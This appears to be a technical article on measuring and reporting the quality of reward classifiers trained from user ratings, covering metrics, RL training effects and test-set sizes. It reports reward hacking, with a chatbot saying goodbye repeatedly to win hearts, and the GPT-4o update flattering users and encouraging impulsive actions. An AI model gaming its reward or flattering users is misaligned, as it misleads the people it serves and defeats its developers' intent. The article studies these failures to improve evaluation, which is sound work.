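Before training, the model did well on conciseness and badly on completeness, as a model that favours short answers would. After training, its overall accuracy was 72.7%, but its accuracy on completeness was still no better than chance. Franzone and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors and found that 55% concerned completeness. In these, the model had typically favoured a shorter answer that left out exceptions or qualifications. They blame the training data, in which refusal pairs outnumbered completeness pairs by 25 to 1.

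## What happens when a classifier with a flattering score is used as a reward?

If the developer in the fifty-rating example uses the constant predictor, with its F1 of 0.889, as a reward, every answer gets a score of 0.80.

In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A constant reward makes all N tie, so the code keeps either a random answer or the first one, which is equivalent to sampling a single answer. If users like 60% of the policy's answers, they will like 60% of the selected ones. With a perfect reward model and four independent answers to choose from, they would like 97% of the selected ones (1 − 0.4⁴).

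Reinforcement learning fares no better. The usual goal is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{KL}$$

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the original model and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is always 0.80, every policy has the same average reward. Only the penalty is left, and it is smallest when the policy doesn't change.

Many training methods compare answers to the same prompt. One of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues. The policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

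$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens with a classifier that recognises easy prompts but ignores the answers, even though its pooled AUC was 0.81 in the earlier two-prompt example.

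Ties can also be a problem for a useful classifier if the developer uses its yes/no predictions as the reward. The classifier in the fifty-rating example predicts "liked" for 76% of answers. If its predictions for four answers to a prompt were independent, all four would get the same label on 34% of prompts, and the policy would learn nothing from those prompts. Using the classifier's predicted probabilities as the reward avoids most of these ties.

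### Small differences, full-sized updates

A trained classifier is rarely exactly constant. It is more likely to give scores that differ in the third decimal place, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes those differences large. Here are four answers to one prompt, scored by two classifiers:

| Answer | Near-constant classifier | Classifier that separates answers | GRPO advantage from either |
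|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.802 | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 0.799 | 0.65 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.799 | 0.65 | −0.82 |

The second classifier's scores are a hundred times as spread out as the first's (standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.0012), but both classifiers produce identical advantages. Adding 0.0001 to the denominator would only lower the near-constant classifier's top advantage from 1.63 to 1.51.

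If the small differences are random, they largely cancel out over many prompts and only make training noisier. Consistent differences are worse. Suppose a classifier gives every answer the same score, except that answers with an exclamation mark score 0.002 higher. It will push the policy towards exclamation marks on every prompt, as strongly as a good classifier would push it towards better answers.

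Without the division, the KL penalty keeps such quirks in check. The policy that maximises the goal above multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the near-constant classifier raises the odds of answer A over answer C by a factor of $e^{0.003/0.05} = 1.06$. Dividing its rewards by their standard deviation first would raise that factor to about $e^{49}$, and the penalty would hardly matter. (GRPO rescales each prompt separately, so this is only an illustration.)

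RLOO, a related method, subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward and doesn't divide the result. Answer A then has an advantage of 0.003 from the near-constant classifier and 0.27 from the other classifier. The near-constant classifier therefore has little effect on training, good or bad.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

The spread of the scores is therefore important in its own right, but pairwise accuracy and AUC depend only on their order.

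Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this spread as reward variance. For a prompt $x$, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers $y$ and $y'$ that the policy writes independently:

$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores. In the four-answer example, the near-constant classifier has a variance 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 22 times as long.

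The proof relies on the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. When reward variance is low, the gradient of the average reward is small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. Low variance therefore guarantees slow training, but the result is only a lower bound on training time, so training can also be slow when variance is high.

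According to a second theorem, for any starting policy there is a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but trains the policy arbitrarily slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the same policy much faster, because it scores one good answer far above the rest. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so the experiments are needed to show whether anything similar happens in practice.

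For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human ratings. They trained five reward models on its preferences, with different shares of the training pairs written by the policy itself, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the models' scores were on a common scale. Four of the six appear here, with ArmoRM itself:

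| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the imperfect models did better than ArmoRM itself. The order can change with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may fall as the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

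Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. These figures come from only six reward models, so the 95% interval for the variance correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, also accounts for much of the negative correlation for accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

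Accuracy still matters in their results. In another experiment, they trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance throughout. Training with it also produced the largest rise in its own reward, but without a matching rise in the true reward.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't fix the problem. When the variance is low, the gradient that developers estimate from a sample of answers may be mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. Best-of-N selection avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

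### Can offline scores predict the result?

The evidence on best-of-N selection agrees with the theory. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. Each model then chose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, which covered areas including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those seven tests.

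The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to roughly 60, while very weak ones gave worse results. Some high-scoring reward models also did much worse, because they were built on a different version of the language model from the policy or had learned from different prompts. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

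In 2024, Frick and colleagues ran an experiment to compare the metrics. They used nine reward models to choose better and worse answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots. Four of the nine were rated slightly lower than the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

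Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best. On questions with checkable answers, accuracy and the rescaled AUC described earlier were the best predictors. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. Frick and colleagues, who had many combinations of metric and category to choose from, report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. With nine models, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.95.

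Frick and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched people's ranking. That agreement had almost no correlation with the quality of the chatbot later trained with the reward model. Meta's correlation of 0.95 between its heart classifier's average scores and live heart rates measures much the same ability, since it compares ten finished versions of a chatbot. The correlation is good evidence that the classifier can help decide which version to release, but weaker evidence that it is a good reward for training. None of the ten versions had been directly optimised for hearts.

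### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, giving the heart classifier a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. In live tests, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
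| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so it predicted the direction of both changes but somewhat overestimated their size. Both predictions are within the 95% intervals for the live results, which are 0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%. Those intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send many. A design effect of only 1.2 would make the interval for the smaller rise include zero, but the evidence for the larger rise is much stronger.

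Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages have little meaning because the helpfulness model used the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives scores no natural zero. If the published figures are raw scores, the drop of 0.25 corresponds to people preferring the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time.

The trained chatbots became more cheerful and ended answers with a follow-up question only half as often. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. But the goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% rise. If the extra responses with "bye" drew twice the usual share of hearts, as in the training data, they would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of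 the rise probably came from the warmer tone. The rise was largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

Nobody could have predicted the goodbyes from the classifier's AUC of 0.85. Messages with "bye" really did draw more hearts, so scoring them higher was correct and would have raised the AUC, but only slightly. If 0.72% of ordinary messages and 1.44% of hearted ones contained the word, a classifier that looked only for "bye" would have an AUC of 0.504. Learning or ignoring this cue could therefore change the AUC by only a few thousandths, less than its standard error of at least 0.011.

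AUC also doesn't distinguish what causes users to give hearts from what merely accompanies them. Hearts and "bye" both tended to come at the end of a conversation, but a policy can say "bye" early without having had a satisfying conversation. Held-out ratings of the old chatbot contain few such premature goodbyes, so they are a poor test of how the classifier would score them. Finally, AUC measured only agreement with hearts, so it could not have shown how much helpfulness would be lost in getting more of them.

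Han and colleagues did test for one shortcut, length, in advance. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), and the trained chatbots' answers stayed within 2% of their original length. To limit the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two rewards.

### The GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also contributed to a better-known failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

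A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the new reward's accuracy or the balance of the ratings, so the episode does not prove that a flattering accuracy or AUC misled anyone.

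OpenAI's update shows how tests can miss the same problems as the reward. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the update. But such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-up was likely to do well. No evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

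### How wrong is a wrong score?

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whether the reward model scores the worse answer slightly or far above the better one. But when a training method uses the size of the scores, the larger mistake can have a much larger effect. In RLOO, for example, the push towards an answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

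In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such mistakes. They trained two reward models on the same human comparisons, in which annotators had used a seven-step scale to rate how much better one answer was than the other. One model used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ignored the size of the preference. The other used an ordinal loss, which learns thresholds between the steps, so that a "significantly better" answer should outscore its rival by more than a "slightly better" one. When a model got a RewardBench pair wrong, they recorded how far the rejected answer outscored the preferred one.

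| | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin of the mistakes | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

If we treat the Bradley-Terry scores as log odds, an average margin of 3.83 means odds of 46 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The ordinal model's average margin is 87% smaller, which Afsharrad and colleagues take to mean that it errs only on ambiguous pairs.

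Much of that reduction may reflect a difference in scale. The comparison uses raw score differences, and the ordinal model was trained with a penalty that kept its thresholds, and with them its scores, from growing. In both models, the largest mistake is about five times the average, as one would expect if scale were the main difference. Scale can't explain the drop from 433 mistakes to 282, however, because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the margins but not the rankings.

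Scale matters if a developer feeds the raw scores into training with a fixed KL penalty, because a wrong answer with a margin of 20 could dominate the update. GRPO's rescaling would remove a uniform difference in scale. Shrinking all the scores reduces the margins of the mistakes but also lowers reward variance. A developer wants a large gap between the answers' scores when the reward model is right and a small one when it is wrong. Ordinal training can help with that only if annotators record how strong their preferences are, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show.

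## How should such a model be tested and its figures reported?

A test set needs enough ratings from the rarer class, because the accuracy on that class is the hardest figure to estimate. To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

ratings. Nobody knows $p$ before the test, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest $n$. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 96 ratings, all from the rarer class. The total depends on how rare that class is:

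| Share of the rarer class | Total ratings, margin of 10 points | Total ratings, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 768 |
| 20% | 480 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

The same formula gives a margin of about 31 points for the ten thumbs-down in the fifty-rating example. If users leave several ratings each, the developer should multiply the required totals by the design effect. With the earlier value of 2.2, the 96 thumbs-down become 211.

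Medical researchers have a rule of thumb for the same problem. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a model on at least 100 "events" (patients who had the outcome being predicted), and ideally 200 or more. They used six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes and the records of more than two million British patients. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, with between 5 and 1,000 events, and compared each sample's results with those for all the patients. As a caution, they cite a test of a surgical risk score on 155 patients, only eight of whom died. The reported c-index, a measure closely related to AUC, was 0.95. In another study, which had a single event, the reported c-index was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

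Later authors usually state the rule as 100 events and 100 non-events. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found in simulations that the 95% interval for AUC can still be 0.14 wide at that size, and that doubling both counts narrows it to 0.09. The width also depends on the spread of the model's predictions, which is not part of the rule. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept the rule as a starting point but prefer to choose a target width and calculate the sample size from it.

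If a classifier has an AUC of 0.75 and the test data has four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide when there are 89 or 138 thumbs-down (445 or 690 ratings in all), depending on which class counts as positive. A developer who wants to use the scores as probabilities needs more ratings. Riley and colleagues simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimates of actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

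### Labelling more of the rarer class

Collecting 96,000 ratings to find 96 hearts would be wasteful. If the labels already exist, as in Meta's logs, the developer can test on every heart and a random sample of the other messages. If people still have to rate the answers, the developer can send them more of those likely to be bad.

Accuracy on such a test set describes an artificial mix of answers. To convert it to the natural mix, in which users like a share $\pi$ of answers, the developer weights the accuracy on each class by that class's natural share:

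$$\text{accuracy at base rate } \pi = \pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{accuracy on thumbs-down}$$

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down answers, and it gets 85 of the thumbs-up and 60 of the thumbs-down right. Its accuracy on this test set is 0.725. If users like 90% of answers in real use, its accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825, while always predicting "liked" would score 0.90. With these class accuracies, the classifier has higher accuracy than always predicting "liked" only where users like fewer than 80% of answers, and higher F1 only where they like fewer than 75%.

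Compared with 200 ratings drawn at random from the natural mix, the balanced test set cuts the standard error of accuracy on thumbs-down from 0.11 to 0.05, but raises the standard error of overall accuracy from 0.027 to 0.033.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends this kind of reweighting over discarding or duplicating test data to imitate real use. The correction also works for other metrics. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains that one can rescale each true class in the confusion matrix to its expected share and compute any metric from the result.

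Reweighting by class assumes that the thumbs-down answers in the test resemble those in real use. Hand-picked terrible answers don't, as the gibberish example showed. The safer method is to draw answers at random with known probabilities and weight each label by the number of answers it represents.

For example, a developer might have 1,000 unrated answers, and the classifier predicts that users will like 760 of them and dislike 240. People rate a random half of the 240, so each of those labels counts twice. They also rate a random tenth of the 760, so each of those labels counts ten times.

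| | Labels | Weight | Estimated number among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted liked, people liked it | 68 | 10 | 680 |
| Predicted liked, people disliked it | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Predicted not liked, people liked it | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Predicted not liked, people disliked it | 60 | 2 | 120 |

The unweighted labels suggest that the classifier catches 60 of 68 bad answers, or 88%. The weighted estimate is 120 of 200, or 60%.

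This sample of 196 labels contains 68 disliked answers, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain about 39. Yet the 60% is no more precise than it would be with a random sample (the standard error is about 0.08 either way), because it depends heavily on only eight labels that each count ten times. The extra labels do give a better estimate of the share of "not liked" predictions that are right. To learn more about the bad answers that the classifier misses, the developer has to label more of the answers it predicts users will like, starting with those just above the cut-off.

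### Letting the model choose what people label

Active sampling uses the classifier's own scores to decide which answers are most worth labelling. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, developed a version for estimating F1 when at most one item in a thousand is positive. It builds on an earlier formula for the best sampling probabilities. Let $s$ be the chance that an item is positive and $G$ the classifier's F1. The sampling probability should be proportional to

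$$\sqrt{s(1-G)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-s)G^2} \;\text{ if predicted positive}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s\,G^2} \;\text{ if predicted negative}$$

With thumbs-down as the positive class, the fifty-rating example has an F1 of 0.545. At that F1, an answer that the classifier flags as bad and that has a 50% chance of being bad should be about four times as likely to go to a rater as an unflagged answer with a 10% chance, and about 14 times as likely as an unflagged answer with a 1% chance.

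The formula is hard to apply because it requires $G$, the figure the developer is trying to estimate, and accurate values of $s$. Poms and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They start with ten labels, use them to correct the model's probabilities and update the estimate of F1, then choose a larger batch. On two large collections of labelled photographs, their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, it could estimate F1 with a variance of 0.005, or a standard error of about 0.07.

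Their method searches only among the items with the highest scores for the rare class, and it widens that range with each round. They acknowledge that this may miss some false negatives. For a reward classifier, those would be bad answers it scores as good, which a policy in training is likely to find and exploit. A developer should therefore also label a random sample of the answers the classifier scores as good.

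Newer work uses prediction-powered inference, described earlier, to combine a few human labels with many from an AI judge. If the squared correlation between judge and people is 0.4, about 294 human ratings and 10,000 judge scores estimate an average as precisely as 480 human ratings alone. Arawjo considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to use, and applies the minimum of 15 items to the human labels too. Judge scores still need correcting when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations of numerical scores, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to produce false findings when agreement was almost perfect by many of the usual measures.

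### The dispute over a single metric

Many researchers want one figure that works for any class mix. Chicco and Jurman argue for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) whenever there is a fixed cut-off, because a model can't get a high MCC by doing well on one class alone. They point out that projects led by the US Food and Drug Administration used it as their main measure. Their 2023 paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, goes further. *TRIAGE*, a recent review of clinical AI, also recommends MCC for imbalanced data, although it says there is still no agreed standard.

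MCC depends on the base rate too. Ferrer rewrites the formula in a way that makes this easy to see. If $r$ is the share of answers the classifier predicts users will like, then

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{r(1-r)}}\;\big(\text{recall} + \text{accuracy on thumbs-down} - 1\big)$$

For the classifier in the fifty-rating example, the bracket is always 0.45, but the square root changes with the mix:

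| Share of liked answers | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| MCC | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The same classifier may therefore have an MCC of 0.26 on one dataset and 0.46 on another. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) also lists this as a drawback when comparing datasets.

Ferrer's other objection is that MCC favours models with lopsided predictions. Suppose that, on a test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives, one model gets 225 of each class wrong, while another misses 450 positives but has no false positives. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.55, but the MCC is 0.10 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Ferrer considers this preference arbitrary, but it has some justification, since all 50 of the second model's positive predictions are right, which some users would value.

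Balanced accuracy avoids both objections. Opitz interprets it as the chance that the model correctly classifies an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Its weakness is that it weights the two classes equally even when that doesn't suit the model's intended use.

Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance if predictions and labels were unrelated but each label remained as common as it is. In the fifty-rating example, 80% of labels and 76% of predictions are "liked", so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.656, and

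$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.656}{1 - 0.656} = 0.42$$

Kappa is 0 for the constant predictor, whereas MCC is undefined. Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of their comparison partly because it is sensitive to how common each label and prediction is, but MCC has a similar weakness. Opitz finds kappa slightly easier to interpret than MCC, and notes that either measure can sometimes rise when a model makes an extra mistake.

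In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 performance measures and warn against 15 of them, including accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa, F1 and MCC. Their main requirement is that a measure be "proper", meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities.

A model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant illustrates the problem. Its probabilities were too low on 894 new patients. Correcting them improved every strictly proper measure, but made almost all the summary measures based on the confusion matrix markedly worse at a cut-off of 10%. That cut-off is common because missing a cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary operation. The corrected model found more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms, and those summary measures don't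 account for the difference in harm.

Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training, is strictly proper. A developer can interpret it by comparing it with the loss of a model that always predicts the base rate, which is 0.50 nats with 80% thumbs-up. If the example's classifier has a log loss of 0.45 on the fifty ratings, its loss is 10% lower than that baseline. In a test set this small, one answer can change the comparison substantially, since a disliked answer given a 0.99 probability of thumbs-up adds 0.09 to the average loss. Log loss also penalises badly scaled probabilities, which do no harm if the developer only wants to rank answers.

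If the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake is known, Ferrer recommends weighting the model's mistakes by harm and dividing their total by the same total for the best constant predictor. A result above 1 means the developer would be better off without the model. In the earlier example, the ratio is 18/30 = 0.60 when accepting a bad answer is weighted three times as heavily as rejecting a good one, and 1 when the weights are equal.

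These measures answer different questions:

| Question | Measure | Classifier | Always "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many predictions are right on this mix? | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| How many would be right if the classes were equally common? | Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| How far does agreement exceed chance? | Kappa | 0.42 | 0 |
| How strongly do predictions and labels correlate on this mix? | MCC | 0.42 | 0 |
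| How often does a liked answer outscore a disliked one? | AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Do the probabilities improve on the base rate? | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Is the model worth using, if accepting a bad answer costs three times as much? | Cost ratio (lower is better) | 0.60 | 1 |

(For log loss and AUC, the constant predictor gives every answer a probability of 0.80.)

Developers seldom explain their choice of metric. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions and found that only about one in ten gave a sensible argument for its metric. This choice can change which system wins. In one competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, the system ranked fifth by average recall over the classes had the highest accuracy of the leading entries.

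A reward classifier is used to rank answers, so AUC is the most relevant of these figures, preferably computed within prompts. If the classifier has a cut-off, the accuracy on each class and the number of ratings in each are more useful than any summary of them.

### Auditing a model card

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its data and test results. Suppose the card for the classifier in the fifty-rating example contains only "50 held-out ratings, accuracy 0.80, F1 0.87, AUC 0.75".

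An accuracy of 0.80 means ten mistakes. If F1 treats "liked" as the positive class, the earlier formula for true negatives and a rounded F1 of 0.87 allow only 6 or 7 of them, and so 34 or 33 true positives. But neither accuracy nor F1 depends on how the ten mistakes divide into false positives and false negatives. That leaves 22 possible matrices. The AUC rules out the two with no false positives, because in those the confusion matrix alone would guarantee an AUC of at least 0.76. Here are three of the remaining twenty:

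| | Most false positives | The real matrix | Fewest false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| False negatives | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| True negatives | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accuracy on thumbs-down | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of always "liked" | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A reader can't tell from the card whether the classifier catches most bad answers or misses most of them, or whether it beats the constant predictor by 12 points or loses to it by 6. These matrices are also wrong if the developer used "not liked" as the positive class or averaged F1 over both classes.

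*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that the total, the base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix. Adding "40 thumbs-up, recall 0.85" to this card would let readers do that.

Small test sets are easier to audit in one respect, because few whole numbers fit the rounded scores. Van Calster and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.82 for the tumour model before correction. With 894 patients, those two figures allow anything from 406 to 452 true positives. (The real number, which they also publish, is 414.)

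Readers cannot calculate from the reported figures how many checkpoints the developer tried, whether the developer chose the cut-off on the same fifty ratings, how many users gave those ratings, or whether the training data also included ratings from any of those users.

### A full report for the fifty-rating example

A report can cover these questions in one page. The example is invented, including the new details here, such as the number of users.

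| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranking candidate answers to a prompt |
| Source of ratings | 300 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users chose to leave on 10,000 chatbot answers |
| Training set | 200 thumbs-up, 50 thumbs-down |
| Test set | 40 thumbs-up, 10 thumbs-down, from 50 users on 50 prompts |
| Split | Random by user, keeping 20% thumbs-down in each part; no user or prompt in both |
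| Checkpoint | Training length chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training set |
| Cut-off | 0.5, fixed before training |
| Use of the test set | Once, after all choices |

The confusion matrix comes next, with the counts rather than percentages:

| | Predicted liked | Predicted not liked |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up (40) | 34 | 6 |
| Thumbs-down (10) | 4 | 6 |

Each result then appears with its interval and the score of a trivial baseline:

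| Measure | Classifier | 95% interval | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.80, always "liked" |
| Accuracy minus baseline | 0 | −0.14 to 0.14 | – |
| Accuracy on thumbs-up | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 1, always "liked" |
| Accuracy on thumbs-down | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0, always "liked" |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.57 to 0.85 | 0.50, any constant |
| F1, "liked" as positive | 0.872 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.889, always "liked" |
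| F1, "not liked" as positive | 0.545 | 0.31 to 0.76 | 0.333, always "not liked" |
| AUC, between prompts | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50, any constant |
| Improvement in log loss over the base rate | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 0, always 0.80 |
| Accuracy if users like 60% of answers | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.85 | 0.60, always "liked" |

(The interval for log loss assumes that the improvement on individual ratings has a standard deviation of 0.42.)

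The table needs two notes below it. The first is that the AUC compares answers to different prompts, so the test did not measure how well the classifier ranks answers to the same prompt, which is its stated purpose. The second is that the last row assumes the answers users disliked but did not rate resemble the ten they rated.

The developer should also publish the fifty scores and labels, after removing anything that identifies users. Van Calster and colleagues did this for all 894 patients in their example, along with the code. The reward classifier's file would need only fifty lines, and a reader could use it to try another cut-off or recompute every figure above.
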